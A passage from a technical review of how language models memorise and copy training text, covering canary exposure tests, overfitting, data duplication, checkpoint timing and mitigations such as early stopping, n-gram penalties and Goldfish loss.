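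They also tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The rate grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. From the smallest model to the largest, that is an increase of roughly 4 to 16 times.

Models trained for one epoch each still don't all fit the data equally well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that larger models fitted the fictional documents faster, so after equal training a larger model is likely to have a lower training loss. Part of the effect of size on the copying rate may therefore come from how closely each model fits the data. Separating the effect of size from that of fit would require comparing the models at equal training loss as well as after equal training.

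## Does copying begin only once a model overfits?

No, a model can memorise individual passages, particularly rare ones, while its validation loss is still falling. In some experiments, though, large-scale copying began only when validation loss started to rise. Both findings can be right because the experiments measured different kinds of copying.

### A secret planted in the training text

The classic evidence that models can memorise text before they overfit comes from *The Secret Sharer*. The researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model to predict the text one character at a time. They stopped training at the lowest validation loss. Given the sentence up to "078-", the model produced the remaining digits under greedy decoding.

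To measure how strongly a model has memorised a secret, they defined a score called exposure. They planted the phrase "The random number is", followed by nine random digits, and called the planted text a canary. After training, they ranked all billion possible numbers by the probability the model gave the sentence with each number in it. The exposure of the planted number is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

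A model that had never seen the number would be equally likely to rank it anywhere, because the researchers chose it at random. The last column shows the resulting chance that an unseen number would get a high exposure score by luck.

| Exposure | Rank among a billion numbers | Chance of ranking at least this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 million | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 125 million | 1 in 8 |
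| 8 | 3.9 million | 1 in 256 |
| 20 | 954 | about 1 in a million |
| 29.9 | 1 | 1 in a billion |

Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also estimated exposure by fitting a curve to the probabilities of a sample of them. These estimates can exceed the true maximum of 29.9.

For a model trained on a tenth of the news text, the canary's exposure reached 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. It jumped each time the model trained on the canary and tended to fall in between. An exposure of 3 could easily be due to chance, but 8 is hard to explain that way.

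When trained on a twentieth of the text, about 250,000 characters, the model soon overfitted. Held-out loss was lowest at epoch 10, when exposure also peaked. After that, the canary ranked first among the billion numbers at every epoch. Early stopping would therefore have selected a checkpoint that had already memorised the canary.

Exposure did not rise further as the model overfitted, and it was lower at epoch 40 than at epoch 10. The probability of producing the canary may still have kept rising, because exposure only measures how the canary ranks against other numbers, and it can't rank higher than first. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that overfitting raises copying rates.

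Ranking first also doesn't guarantee that a model will write the secret. In one case the planted number was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable number, but greedy decoding would still have started with the wrong digit. The researchers wrote a search algorithm to recover such numbers. For secrets with about a billion possible values, the algorithm always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when the exposure was below 31.

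Other standard precautions against overfitting didn't reduce memorisation either. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced overfitting on the small sample but had no effect on exposure. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made no statistically significant difference to exposure at rates that didn't reduce accuracy.

Models also memorised secrets that had not been planted. The researchers trained separate models on the emails of Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers, and stopped training each one at its lowest validation loss. They recovered three of the ten secrets they list.

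But models don't always memorise before they overfit. The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. It showed no measurable memorisation of canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for the search algorithm to recover it.

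### What larger models learn before they overfit

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) studied ordinary text instead of planted secrets. The paper counts a token as memorised if the model ranks it first when given the true text before it. Its measure, exact memorisation, is the share of training tokens that pass this test. If a model's top choice is right for 450 of 1,000 training tokens, its exact memorisation is 45%.

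Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and took overfitting to begin in the first epoch when validation perplexity rose. Larger models had generally memorised more of the training text before that epoch. The same was true of models trained to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. They conclude that overfitting alone can't explain why larger models memorise more.

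This is weaker evidence of early copying than the paper's title suggests. As the paper acknowledges, its measure is the same as accuracy, and it includes tokens that any competent model could guess. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so part of the increase, perhaps most of it, could come from better prediction of English in general. Subtracting each model's accuracy on held-out text would help separate memorisation from this general ability. High accuracy on single tokens also doesn't imply that a model can recite long passages, since one wrong token breaks an exact copy.

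Tirumala and colleagues found that a model with 355 million parameters memorised nouns, names and numerals noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. They think that names and numbers help the model to identify individual passages. In support of this, a smaller model memorised faster when they added a unique number to the start of every training example. Names and numbers are also the details most likely to be private.

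### Support from image models

Work on images shows a similar pattern. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) studied variational autoencoders, which learn to generate images by compressing and reconstructing them. They scored each training image by how much its log-probability fell when they left it out of the training data, averaged over many training runs.

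In models trained on images of handwritten digits, the most memorised images already had high memorisation scores before any gap opened between training loss and test loss. At a lower learning rate no gap appeared, but some scores remained high. Training on one image raised its log-probability from −178 to −97, about the average for images of that digit. The researchers conclude that early stopping "would not fully alleviate memorization".

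Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, planted a tiny letter A in a single training image. Image classifiers became sensitive to the letter before they overfitted on average, and early stopping didn't prevent this. Neither study measured the copying of text, but both show that average loss may not reveal the memorisation of a single example.

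### Where copying did wait for overfitting

The best evidence on the other side comes from Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They trained masked diffusion models, which learn to restore tokens that have been replaced by blanks. Such a model generates text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. Most language models are instead autoregressive, writing from left to right.

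Their character-level text model had about 165 million parameters. They trained it on 64 to 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text, each 256 characters long. At regular checkpoints, they generated 1,024 texts without a prompt and compared each with the closest training sequence.

Favero and colleagues measured copying by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. For example, "the sea is calm" and "the sea is cold" have 15 characters each and differ in two, so 87% of their characters match. They averaged this over all generated texts.

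At first, validation loss fell and the model wrote new text. Copies and near-copies began to appear when validation loss began to rise. The number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training sequences. Each step used 64 sequences, so copying began after roughly the same number of epochs whatever the size of the training set.

Favero and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified mathematical model. Training minimises an average over all the examples, so a detail found in only one of P examples has a weight of 1/P. The time to learn such details grows at least in proportion to P. Patterns shared by many examples keep their weight as the training set grows, so the time to learn them doesn't depend on P. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the model has learned the shared patterns but not yet the individual examples.

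Their image experiments support this more strongly because they counted individual copies instead of averaging similarity. They trained one model on 16,384 small photographs and generated 32,768 images at each checkpoint to test for copies. They reported a copy rate of 0% when the model's training and validation losses separated. In another experiment, they trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs. Given the same random starting noise, the two models produced nearly identical faces until memorisation began, so their output can't have depended much on which photographs each had seen.

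The text test is much less sensitive to rare copying. One perfect copy among 1,024 generated texts would raise the average match by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart. The test also compares characters position by position, so a copied phrase that starts one character late scores almost nothing. The result is good evidence that wholesale copying began with overfitting, but the model could have copied a few passages earlier.

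### Why the findings differ

The amount of training text can't be the whole explanation, because the overfitting run in *The Secret Sharer* and the largest text run by Favero and colleagues used almost the same amount. The two runs differed in nearly everything else.

| | *The Secret Sharer* | Favero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | about 250,000 characters of news | 262,144 characters of Wikipedia |
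| Model | autoregressive, about 600,000 parameters | masked diffusion, about 165 million parameters |
| Text tested | one planted random number | all the training sequences |
| Test | rank of the number after a fixed phrase | average similarity of unprompted text to the closest training sequence |
| When held-out loss was lowest | secret memorised | copying just beginning |

**Average loss and individual passages.** The designs best support the explanation that a model can memorise individual passages with little change in its average loss. A nine-digit random number contains about 30 bits of information, so memorising it lowers the average training loss over 250,000 characters by about 0.0001 bits per character. A developer watching the loss curves wouldn't notice a change that small, as with the telephone numbers in the earlier example.

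Tirumala and colleagues also found that loss can change without a matching change in correct predictions. They trained models once on a batch of new text, then continued with the usual training data. In many of these experiments, the share of the batch that the model predicted correctly levelled off while perplexity kept rising.

*TRAP* tests this explanation by fine-tuning autoregressive models on invented job applications and asking for each applicant's portal number, which follows from details in the application by an unstated rule. It varies only the difficulty of the rule and keeps the applications the same. To test for memorisation, it removes the application and checks whether the model still favours the right number.

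When the rule was easy, the models learned it, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had memorised almost nothing. That checkpoint had memorised more when the rule was too hard to learn. A model is therefore more likely to memorise text before validation loss reaches its minimum if it can't predict that text from general patterns.

In a related experiment, models had to give some applicants' favourite numbers, which were random and appeared nowhere in the applications. The models memorised these numbers more strongly when the examples containing them were a small minority among easier ones. This is probably because the easier examples keep validation loss falling, so early stopping happens later and the models train for longer on the random numbers.

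But rarity can't be the full explanation. Slack and Al Moubayed, without relying on planted secrets, found high rates of memorisation in fine-tuning before validation perplexity reached its lowest value. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation in the Pythia models developed while they were learning basic language skills, or even before.

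Whether a test prompts the model probably matters, but no experiment described here ran both prompted and unprompted tests on the same language model throughout training. An unprompted test could easily miss a memorised secret. Suppose the secret occurs once in five million characters of training text, and the model produces it about as often. A sample of 1,024 texts of 256 characters each would have only about a 5% chance of containing it, while a prompt with the right opening could reveal it immediately.

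Experiments on images provide more direct evidence. Van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between their score and the distance from training images to generated ones. A test that looks for close copies in a model's output can therefore miss examples that have strongly affected the model's probabilities.

The idea that diffusion models memorise later than autoregressive ones is mostly conjecture. They might do so because different tokens are masked each time a passage is repeated in training. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes this as training on many different orders of the same tokens, of which left to right is only one. Fitting the passage in all these orders may take longer, but checking this would require training both kinds of model on the same text and testing them in the same way at every checkpoint.

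Existing comparisons don't settle the matter, partly because their results depend on the test. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, prompted diffusion and autoregressive models with the openings of training passages that contained personal information. The diffusion models reproduced substantially less of that information. They reproduced more training text word for word when they filled in the blanks over more steps, so sampling settings can also change the measured rate.

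Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that prompting diffusion models with only the opening of a text understates what the models have memorised. Giving fine-tuned models the text on both sides of the missing personal details recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as giving them the opening alone. One diffusion model leaked more email addresses than an autoregressive model of similar size that was tested with openings and greedy decoding.

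Diffusion models can memorise their training data. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026), a model trained on small sets of images reproduced them both from heavily masked versions and from scratch. It is not known whether diffusion models start memorising later than autoregressive models under equal conditions. A good way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the test would be to plant canaries in the training text used by Favero and colleagues, then measure exposure and unprompted copying at each checkpoint.

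### What early stopping can promise

Early stopping usually leaves a model with less memorised text than further training would. *TRAP* compared the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss to a later one for many combinations of model, data and settings. The later checkpoint had memorised more in the large majority of cases. Memorisation typically kept rising until training had run for about ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss, then levelled off.

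For models and data like those of Favero and colleagues, early stopping can also prevent wholesale copying in unprompted text, but the resulting model may not be very good. In an experiment with an artificial grammar, a model trained on 256 strings produced grammatical output only once it was copying those strings, so stopping before copying began would have left its output ungrammatical. With 16,384 strings, the model learned the grammar before it began copying.

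Early stopping doesn't guarantee that any particular passage is safe, and reaching the lowest validation loss doesn't show that a model has memorised nothing. A developer worried about rare secrets should plant canaries and measure their exposure at the checkpoint they intend to release. If exposure is too high, differential privacy is a better remedy than early stopping. In *The Secret Sharer*, it cut a canary's exposure from 31 to 2.8 while raising test loss from 1.17 to 1.26, though that version added too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee. Stronger versions reduced exposure to as little as 1.1, about what chance would produce, but raised test loss to 1.69.

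## What shapes the rate when a model sees most text only once?

Early stopping suits a model trained on a small body of text many times. Large language models do most of their learning in pre-training, the first stage, which covers hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, usually in about one pass. Validation loss generally keeps falling until the end of such a run, so it gives developers no reason to stop early. The model still memorises some passages, and the number a test finds depends largely on how often the passages occur in the data, when the model was last trained on them, and which checkpoint researchers test.

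### Why early stopping has little to do

In a single pass, almost every batch of training text is new to the model, so the loss on a batch just before the model learns from it is close to a validation loss. The training and validation curves therefore don't separate as they did in the invented run at the start. Developers normally fix the number of training tokens in advance and schedule the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, to fall to a low value by the end.

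"One pass" is often approximate. For example, the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile went through it about one and a half times. Repetition may become more common because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. Many passes over a small collection bring overfitting back, as in the 100-epoch run in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*.

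Stronger weight decay can also reduce overfitting, as an alternative to early stopping. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited models to 200 million tokens and found that those trained with standard methods overfitted. For the models that were largest relative to their data, the best weight decay was 30 times the usual setting.

### How often a passage occurs

A model trained for one pass over a dataset can still see a passage many times if the dataset contains many copies of it. The most common software licences, for example, appear tens of thousands of times in the Pile.

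In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each extra copy of a document in the training data. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has published the data and its order, and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. To select these, they paired documents of similar type, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to include. They calculated the effect of training on a document as the fall in its loss compared with the published model, minus the corresponding fall for its omitted partner.

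These results are for scientific papers. The last column is calculated from the fall in loss, assuming that the fall is spread evenly across each paper.

| Copies in the training data | Fall in loss per token | Increase in the probability of a 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 3 times |
| 2 | 0.040 | 7 times |
| 4 | 0.080 | 55 times |
| 8 | 0.159 | 2,900 times |
| 16 | 0.328 | 13 million times |
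| 32 | 0.726 | 6 × 10¹⁵ times |

The loss on a passage falls roughly in proportion to the number of copies, so the probability of reproducing the passage rises exponentially. But most passages start with a very low probability. A passage with a loss of 2.0 per token would still have a loss of about 1.3 after 32 copies, while a 50-token suffix needs a loss below 0.14 to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reproduced. An extraction test could therefore give a rate of zero for papers that have clearly affected the model.

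Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a broader experiment in *Hubble*, starting from the beginning of pre-training. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair, and randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256.

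When a passage was repeated the same number of times, the models trained on 500 billion tokens had memorised less than those trained on 100 billion in nearly every test. Memorisation therefore depends on how common a passage is relative to the rest of the data, as well as on the number of copies. The larger models had memorised more at the same number of copies.

The number of copies needed to detect memorisation again depended on the measure. When the smaller collection contained four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that collection had a significantly lower loss on the passage than a model trained without it. A test of verbatim reproduction showed no difference until there were 16 copies.

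How a model trains on the copies also affects the rate. In fill-in-the-middle training, which many code-writing models use, developers move a middle section of each text to the end, so the model learns to supply it from the text before and after. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained one 3-billion-parameter model this way and another in the usual left-to-right order. Each made one pass over about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times.

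Each model received 100 tokens from an excerpt, and the next 32 counted as extractable if the model gave them a probability of at least 0.1%. Of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. The left-to-right rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, so each doubling added a similar amount. The fill-in-the-middle rate started lower but rose roughly linearly, and was higher at 128 copies. With longer target passages, the fill-in-the-middle rate overtook the left-to-right rate at a higher number of copies.

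von Arx and Dieudonné attribute the difference to the random choice of a new middle section for each copy, which gives the model a different view of the excerpt each time. The two models did about equally well on standard benchmarks, so a difference in general ability is an unlikely explanation. The rate also depended on where the test began, since both models recalled the openings of excerpts much better than passages chosen at random from within them.

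### When the model last saw it

A model can lose what it learned from a passage as it trains on other text. A falling rate is hard to interpret from the passage's loss alone, because the model is also getting better at predicting text in general. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separated these effects with difference-in-differences, a method from economics:

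memorisation = (change in score for trained passages) − (change in score for validation passages)

The score is the log-probability the model gives a passage. The method compares the change in score for trained passages with the change for validation passages, both measured from just before the model trained on the first group to the checkpoint of interest. If the trained passages improve by 0.05 and the validation passages by 0.02, the estimated effect of training is 0.03. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without that training. The estimate is an average over passages seen at about the same time, so it doesn't show which of them the model memorised.

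Lesci and colleagues repeated the calculation for text seen at different points in Pythia's first epoch and for every later checkpoint, and called the results a memorisation profile. The immediate effect was larger in bigger models and when the learning rate was high. The effect then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 of the 143,000 training steps. By the end of the first epoch, it was no longer statistically detectable for many groups of passages, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent groups.

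This conflicts with the paper that introduced Pythia, which found that a passage's position in training made no difference. Lesci and colleagues suspect the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods. Another possible reason, suggested by Banaei and colleagues' experiment, is that position can have two opposite effects that cancel out.

Banaei and colleagues tested 24 checkpoints to track documents that the model saw only once. For documents inserted near the start of the stage, the loss fell by 0.084 per token at the first checkpoint afterwards, but only 21% of that effect remained at the end. For documents inserted near the end, when the learning rate was close to zero, the loss initially fell by only 0.022, but 82% of that effect remained. The final effect was about 0.018 in both cases. Someone who tested only the final checkpoint would conclude that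 the model had forgotten nothing, even though it had lost most of what it learned from the early documents.

The two effects don't always cancel. Wei and colleagues trained further models with all the insertions in one part of the run. The model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that saw them throughout. The copies were equally crowded together in both cases, so crowding can't explain the difference between these two models. The contrast with OLMo 2 may be partly because the learning rate in these runs fell only to a tenth of its peak, so late passages still had a substantial effect.

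Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training. The OLMo 2 result suggests that this would reduce memorisation much less when the learning rate falls to zero.

Forgetting may also affect common and rare passages differently. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* examined passages that the final Pythia models could recite. At successive checkpoints, it simulated a training step and checked whether the weight changes caused by other text would improve or worsen the model's prediction of each passage. For passages with more than five copies in the data, the other text tended to worsen the prediction, so the model needed further copies to offset the loss. For memorised passages with five copies or fewer, the average effect was close to zero.

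This helps explain how a model can recite something it saw only a few times, but it doesn't mean that models usually retain rare passages. The study selected only passages that the final model could recite, so it excluded any that the model had memorised and then forgotten. The OLMo 2 experiment shows that the effect can fade considerably for ordinary documents seen once.

### Which checkpoint the researchers test

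Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a developer could test a partly trained model and abandon the run if the model was going to memorise something sensitive. They prompted Pythia checkpoints with 32 tokens and counted a passage as memorised if greedy decoding produced the next 32. The passages came from the first 23 million training sequences, which every tested checkpoint had already been trained on.

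The table gives their results for the 12-billion-parameter model. The last column divides recall by precision to give the checkpoint's rate as a share of the final rate.

| Share of training completed | Precision: passages recited at this checkpoint that the final model also recites | Recall: passages the final model recites that this checkpoint already does | Rate relative to the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
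| 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% | 54% |
| 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% | 70% |
| 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% | 88% |
| 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% | 97% |

A passage that the model can recite early in training will probably stay memorised, but an early failure to recite a passage is poor evidence that the model won't memorise it later. The memorisation rate on the same passages nearly doubled between the first checkpoint and the end of training, and overfitting isn't needed to explain the increase. Later copies of the same text may account for some of it. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of a coding error, so citations of that draft may make early tests look more reliable than they are.

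Smaller models also poorly predicted which passages the largest model would recite. The 410-million-parameter model recited only 40% of those passages. Lesci and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.80 between the memorisation profiles of models of these two sizes. The findings are compatible because a small model can be used to predict when memorisation will be strong on average, even if it can't be used to predict which passages a larger model will recite.

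*Don't Forget!* found signs of memorisation much earlier by looking at loss. In Pythia 1B, the average loss on memorised passages diverged from that on comparable passages at step 256 for passages with many copies and at step 1,000 for those with few, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost double the figure for the comparable passages. But halfway through training, the model could still recite slightly less than half of the memorised passages in full, because a single wrong token fails the strict test.

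The researchers could tell memorised passages from the others with 90.6% accuracy at step 10,000, using the loss and their measurements of training steps. But half of their 128 passages were memorised, which is far from typical. If only 1% were memorised, and the method were equally accurate for memorised and other passages, about nine in ten of the passages it flagged would be false alarms. Prediction seems easier in fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues used only the model before fine-tuning. In most cases, they could rank a passage the model would later memorise above one it wouldn't at least 90% of the time.

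The same checkpoint can give different results on different computers. *Don't Forget!* took its memorised passages from Biderman and colleagues' published list, but could not reproduce 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, so the likely cause is small numerical differences in hardware and software, which can change the top-ranked token when two are almost equally probable. The overall rate may change by less than 10–20%, because other passages could start to pass the test for the same reason. But a small difference between two published rates could still come entirely from hardware and software.

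### Overfitting to a passage

A model can overfit to a passage while still improving on text in general. Overfitting to a passage means that training on it lowered the passage's loss by much more than learning from similar text can explain. A low loss alone doesn't show this. In the OLMo 2 experiment, loss also fell by 0.042 per token on held-out scientific papers, probably because the model had trained on other papers. That drop is almost twice the additional drop from training on a particular paper once.

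Overfitting to a passage doesn't necessarily make a model worse overall. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the models that received the insertions, which made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens. But they found that the models did worse on text very similar to what they had memorised. Some of the inserted test questions came from WinoGrande, a benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs in which a small change of wording reverses the answer. For example, the missing word in "The jug didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too big" is "jug", but changing "big" to "small" makes it "box".

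When a model had trained on one sentence of a pair, it did worse on the other sentence than on questions from pairs it had never seen. It had apparently learned the first sentence's answer along with the wording, and repeated that answer for the second sentence, where it was wrong. This is ordinary overfitting, since fitting the training text more closely made the model less accurate on new text. Validation loss averaged over general web text would be very unlikely to reveal it, because hardly any of that text is as similar to a memorised question as the other sentence in its pair.

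## Which checkpoint gives the best balance of copying and performance?

The best checkpoint depends on how a developer measures performance and how much harm a copied passage would do. In one study of fine-tuning, stopping earlier cut copying by more than half but lowered task performance by about 8 points. In another, models that had fitted their training examples almost perfectly were far better at reasoning than models that had seen each example once, despite having higher validation loss.

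### Stopping when partial copies become common

Slack and Al Moubayed looked for a stopping rule based directly on copying. They fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples per dataset, for up to eight epochs. The 11 datasets included film reviews, medical abstracts, news articles and general instructions with answers. In what they call instruction tuning, each example included an instruction, such as a request for a summary. In domain adaptation, they removed the instruction and trained on the rest.

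After every epoch, they ran the usual greedy extraction test on the fine-tuning data, but with prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens and a 20-token suffix. They avoided shorter prefixes because these often occur in several texts, and longer ones because too few examples were long enough.

They also measured partial copying. Their n-gram memorisation score is the share of 4-, 5- and 6-grams that match between the model's continuation and the true suffix, in any order. This is a form of n-gram overlap, but it compares the output with one suffix instead of the whole training set. In the earlier example of a 20-token passage with only the tenth token wrong, 33 of the 48 n-grams of these lengths match, so the score is 69% even though the passage fails the exact test.

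Slack and Al Moubayed looked at the scores of passages one epoch before a model first copied them exactly. In most epochs, the median of these scores was well above the average for passages the model never copied. The gap was largest for summarisation and instruction following, and it widened with model size. The score therefore gives some warning of exact copying. But Slack and Al Moubayed don't report how many high-scoring passages the models went on to copy, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

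Their rule stops training when the average score over the fine-tuning data passes 20 out of 100. They chose 20 after trying several thresholds, so other data may need a different one.

Every exact copy scores 100, so the exact-copy rate can't be higher than the average score for the same passages, and a limit on the score also limits exact copying. The exact-copy rate can be much lower than the score, though. A model that got only the first seven tokens of every suffix right would score about 19 without copying any suffix in full.

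Like validation loss, the average can still fail to show that a model has memorised individual passages. If the model fully memorised 50 of 5,000 examples, these would add only one point to the score.

### What the stopping rule costs

Slack and Al Moubayed compared the n-gram rule with two common ways to choose a checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity led to the most copying, especially after instruction tuning. Choosing the one with the best task score, such as accuracy, led to less copying but noticeably worse perplexity. They suggest that task performance depends more on abilities the model had before fine-tuning, so it peaks when the model has memorised less.

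The n-gram rule led to less copying than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity or the one with the highest task score. Slack and Al Moubayed also write that it kept better accuracy and perplexity than those two rules. Within a single run, this can only be true of the two measures taken together, because no checkpoint can have a lower perplexity than the one chosen for its perplexity, or a higher task score than the one chosen for its task score.

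The table gives their results for six models, averaged over question answering, summarisation and instruction following. The numbers in brackets show how far task performance fell below the best result without any countermeasure. The last two columns are for changes to the training loss, which the next part explains.

| Model | Copying without countermeasures | Stopping at an n-gram score of 20 | N-gram penalty | Goldfish loss |
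|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% (7.4) | 3.7% (5.3) | 4.3% (5.1) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.0% | 7.2% (7.4) | 4.8% (5.3) | 5.3% (5.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 7.6% (7.5) | 4.9% (5.3) | 4.7% (5.3) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% (8.7) | 5.4% (4.5) | 6.3% (5.5) |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% (8.0) | 6.5% (4.3) | 7.5% (4.4) |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% (7.9) | 7.4% (5.0) | 8.3% (5.2) |

For Pythia 12B, the rule cut copying from 21.8% to 9.8%, and task performance fell by about 8 points. A loss of that size could easily decide whether a model is worth using, although the abstract describes it as "minimal". The figure is also an average of different measures, including accuracy and the similarity of a summary to a reference text, so it is hard to say what 8 points would mean for any one task.

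The reductions are surprisingly uniform. In all 18 combinations of model and task behind the averages, the n-gram rule left between 44.7% and 45.0% of the original copying. One would expect much more variation, because models memorise at different speeds and the researchers tested them only after whole epochs. The paper doesn't comment on this. Until someone repeats the experiment, the finding that the rule reduces copying is more trustworthy than the exact size of the reduction.

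The paper also reports no false-positive floor, and a 20-token suffix is easier to guess than the usual 50-token one. Guessing is unlikely to account for most of a rate like 21.8%, since OLMo 2's floor was below 2% even for 10-token suffixes, but formulaic text could have a higher floor. Some of the medical and Wikipedia text may also have been in the models' pre-training data, so some passages may have been extractable before fine-tuning began.

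### Changing the loss instead of the checkpoint

A developer can also train the model differently, so that it copies less at every checkpoint. Slack and Al Moubayed tried adding a penalty to the loss for n-grams that the model has become much more confident about during fine-tuning:

penalty = λ × Σ [max(0, p(g) − p₀(g) − τ)]²

Here p(g) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an n-gram g, and p₀(g) is the probability the original model gave it. The margin τ is the increase allowed before the penalty applies, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With a margin of 0.1, an n-gram whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.65 exceeds the margin by 0.5 and adds 0.25λ to the loss, while one that rises from 0.05 to 0.12 adds nothing. The original model has to run alongside the new one to compute p₀.

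They compared this penalty with Goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024). Goldfish loss excludes a fixed fraction of tokens, such as one in four, from the loss. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it recites a passage, it has to guess each excluded token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original text.

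The method must omit the same tokens every time a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to omit each token by applying a hash function (a fixed formula) to the 13 tokens before it. The same 13 tokens always lead to the same decision, even in another document.

In the hardest test of Goldfish loss, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. With the ordinary loss, it memorised 84 of the articles word for word. With Goldfish loss, which omitted one token in four from the loss calculation, it memorised none. A smaller model was also pre-trained on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 passages repeated 50 times. When Goldfish loss omitted one token in three or four, the model reproduced those passages about as poorly as a model that had never seen them.

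Performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed, but Goldfish loss needs more computation. If the loss omits one token in four, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to train on predictions of 20 billion.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that, in much larger models of 70 and 405 billion parameters, Goldfish loss brought exact copying close to the rate for text not used in training. Copying still rose slightly in the 405-billion model, probably because it had already learned some of the tokens that Goldfish loss omits during pre-training. The same could happen in any fine-tuning run whose data overlap with what the model has already seen.

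In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, the two changes to the loss, Goldfish loss and the n-gram penalty, both led to less copying and better performance than the stopping rule. Averaged over the six models, copying was 18.4% without countermeasures, 8.3% with the stopping rule, 6.1% with Goldfish loss and 5.4% with the n-gram penalty. The paper reports that the penalty reduces copying by about 40% compared with the stopping rule, but its averages give a reduction of 34%. Compared with no countermeasure, the penalty reduces copying by 70%.

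The penalty's small advantage over Goldfish loss is less certain. Slack and Al Moubayed say their version of Goldfish loss randomly samples the tokens to omit. If they drew a new sample in each epoch, they tested a weaker method than the one Hans and colleagues recommend.

The 20-token suffix also puts Goldfish loss at a disadvantage. Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect of Goldfish loss with a model that gives each trained token a probability of 0.999 and each omitted token 0.95, with one token in three omitted. The chance of reproducing a 256-token passage falls from 77% to 1%. By the same calculation, the chance for a 20-token passage falls only from 98% to 70%.

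The effect is larger when the method omits fewer tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that omitting 2% of tokens prevented models with up to 8 billion parameters from reciting 500-token continuations, even after 128 exposures. But if the omitted tokens are spread at random, two-thirds of 20-token suffixes contain none of them. A model could therefore do very well in tests on long passages and still recite addresses or telephone numbers.

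*TRAP* supports this concern. It tested Goldfish loss, weight decay, dropout and several other methods on short sensitive details, such as the names and email addresses in student essays. Training stopped at each model's lowest validation loss. Goldfish loss and most of the other methods barely reduced memorisation of these details. The paper's memorisation scores detect any unusual rise in the probability of a detail, even if the model would not produce it, so they are stricter than an extraction test.

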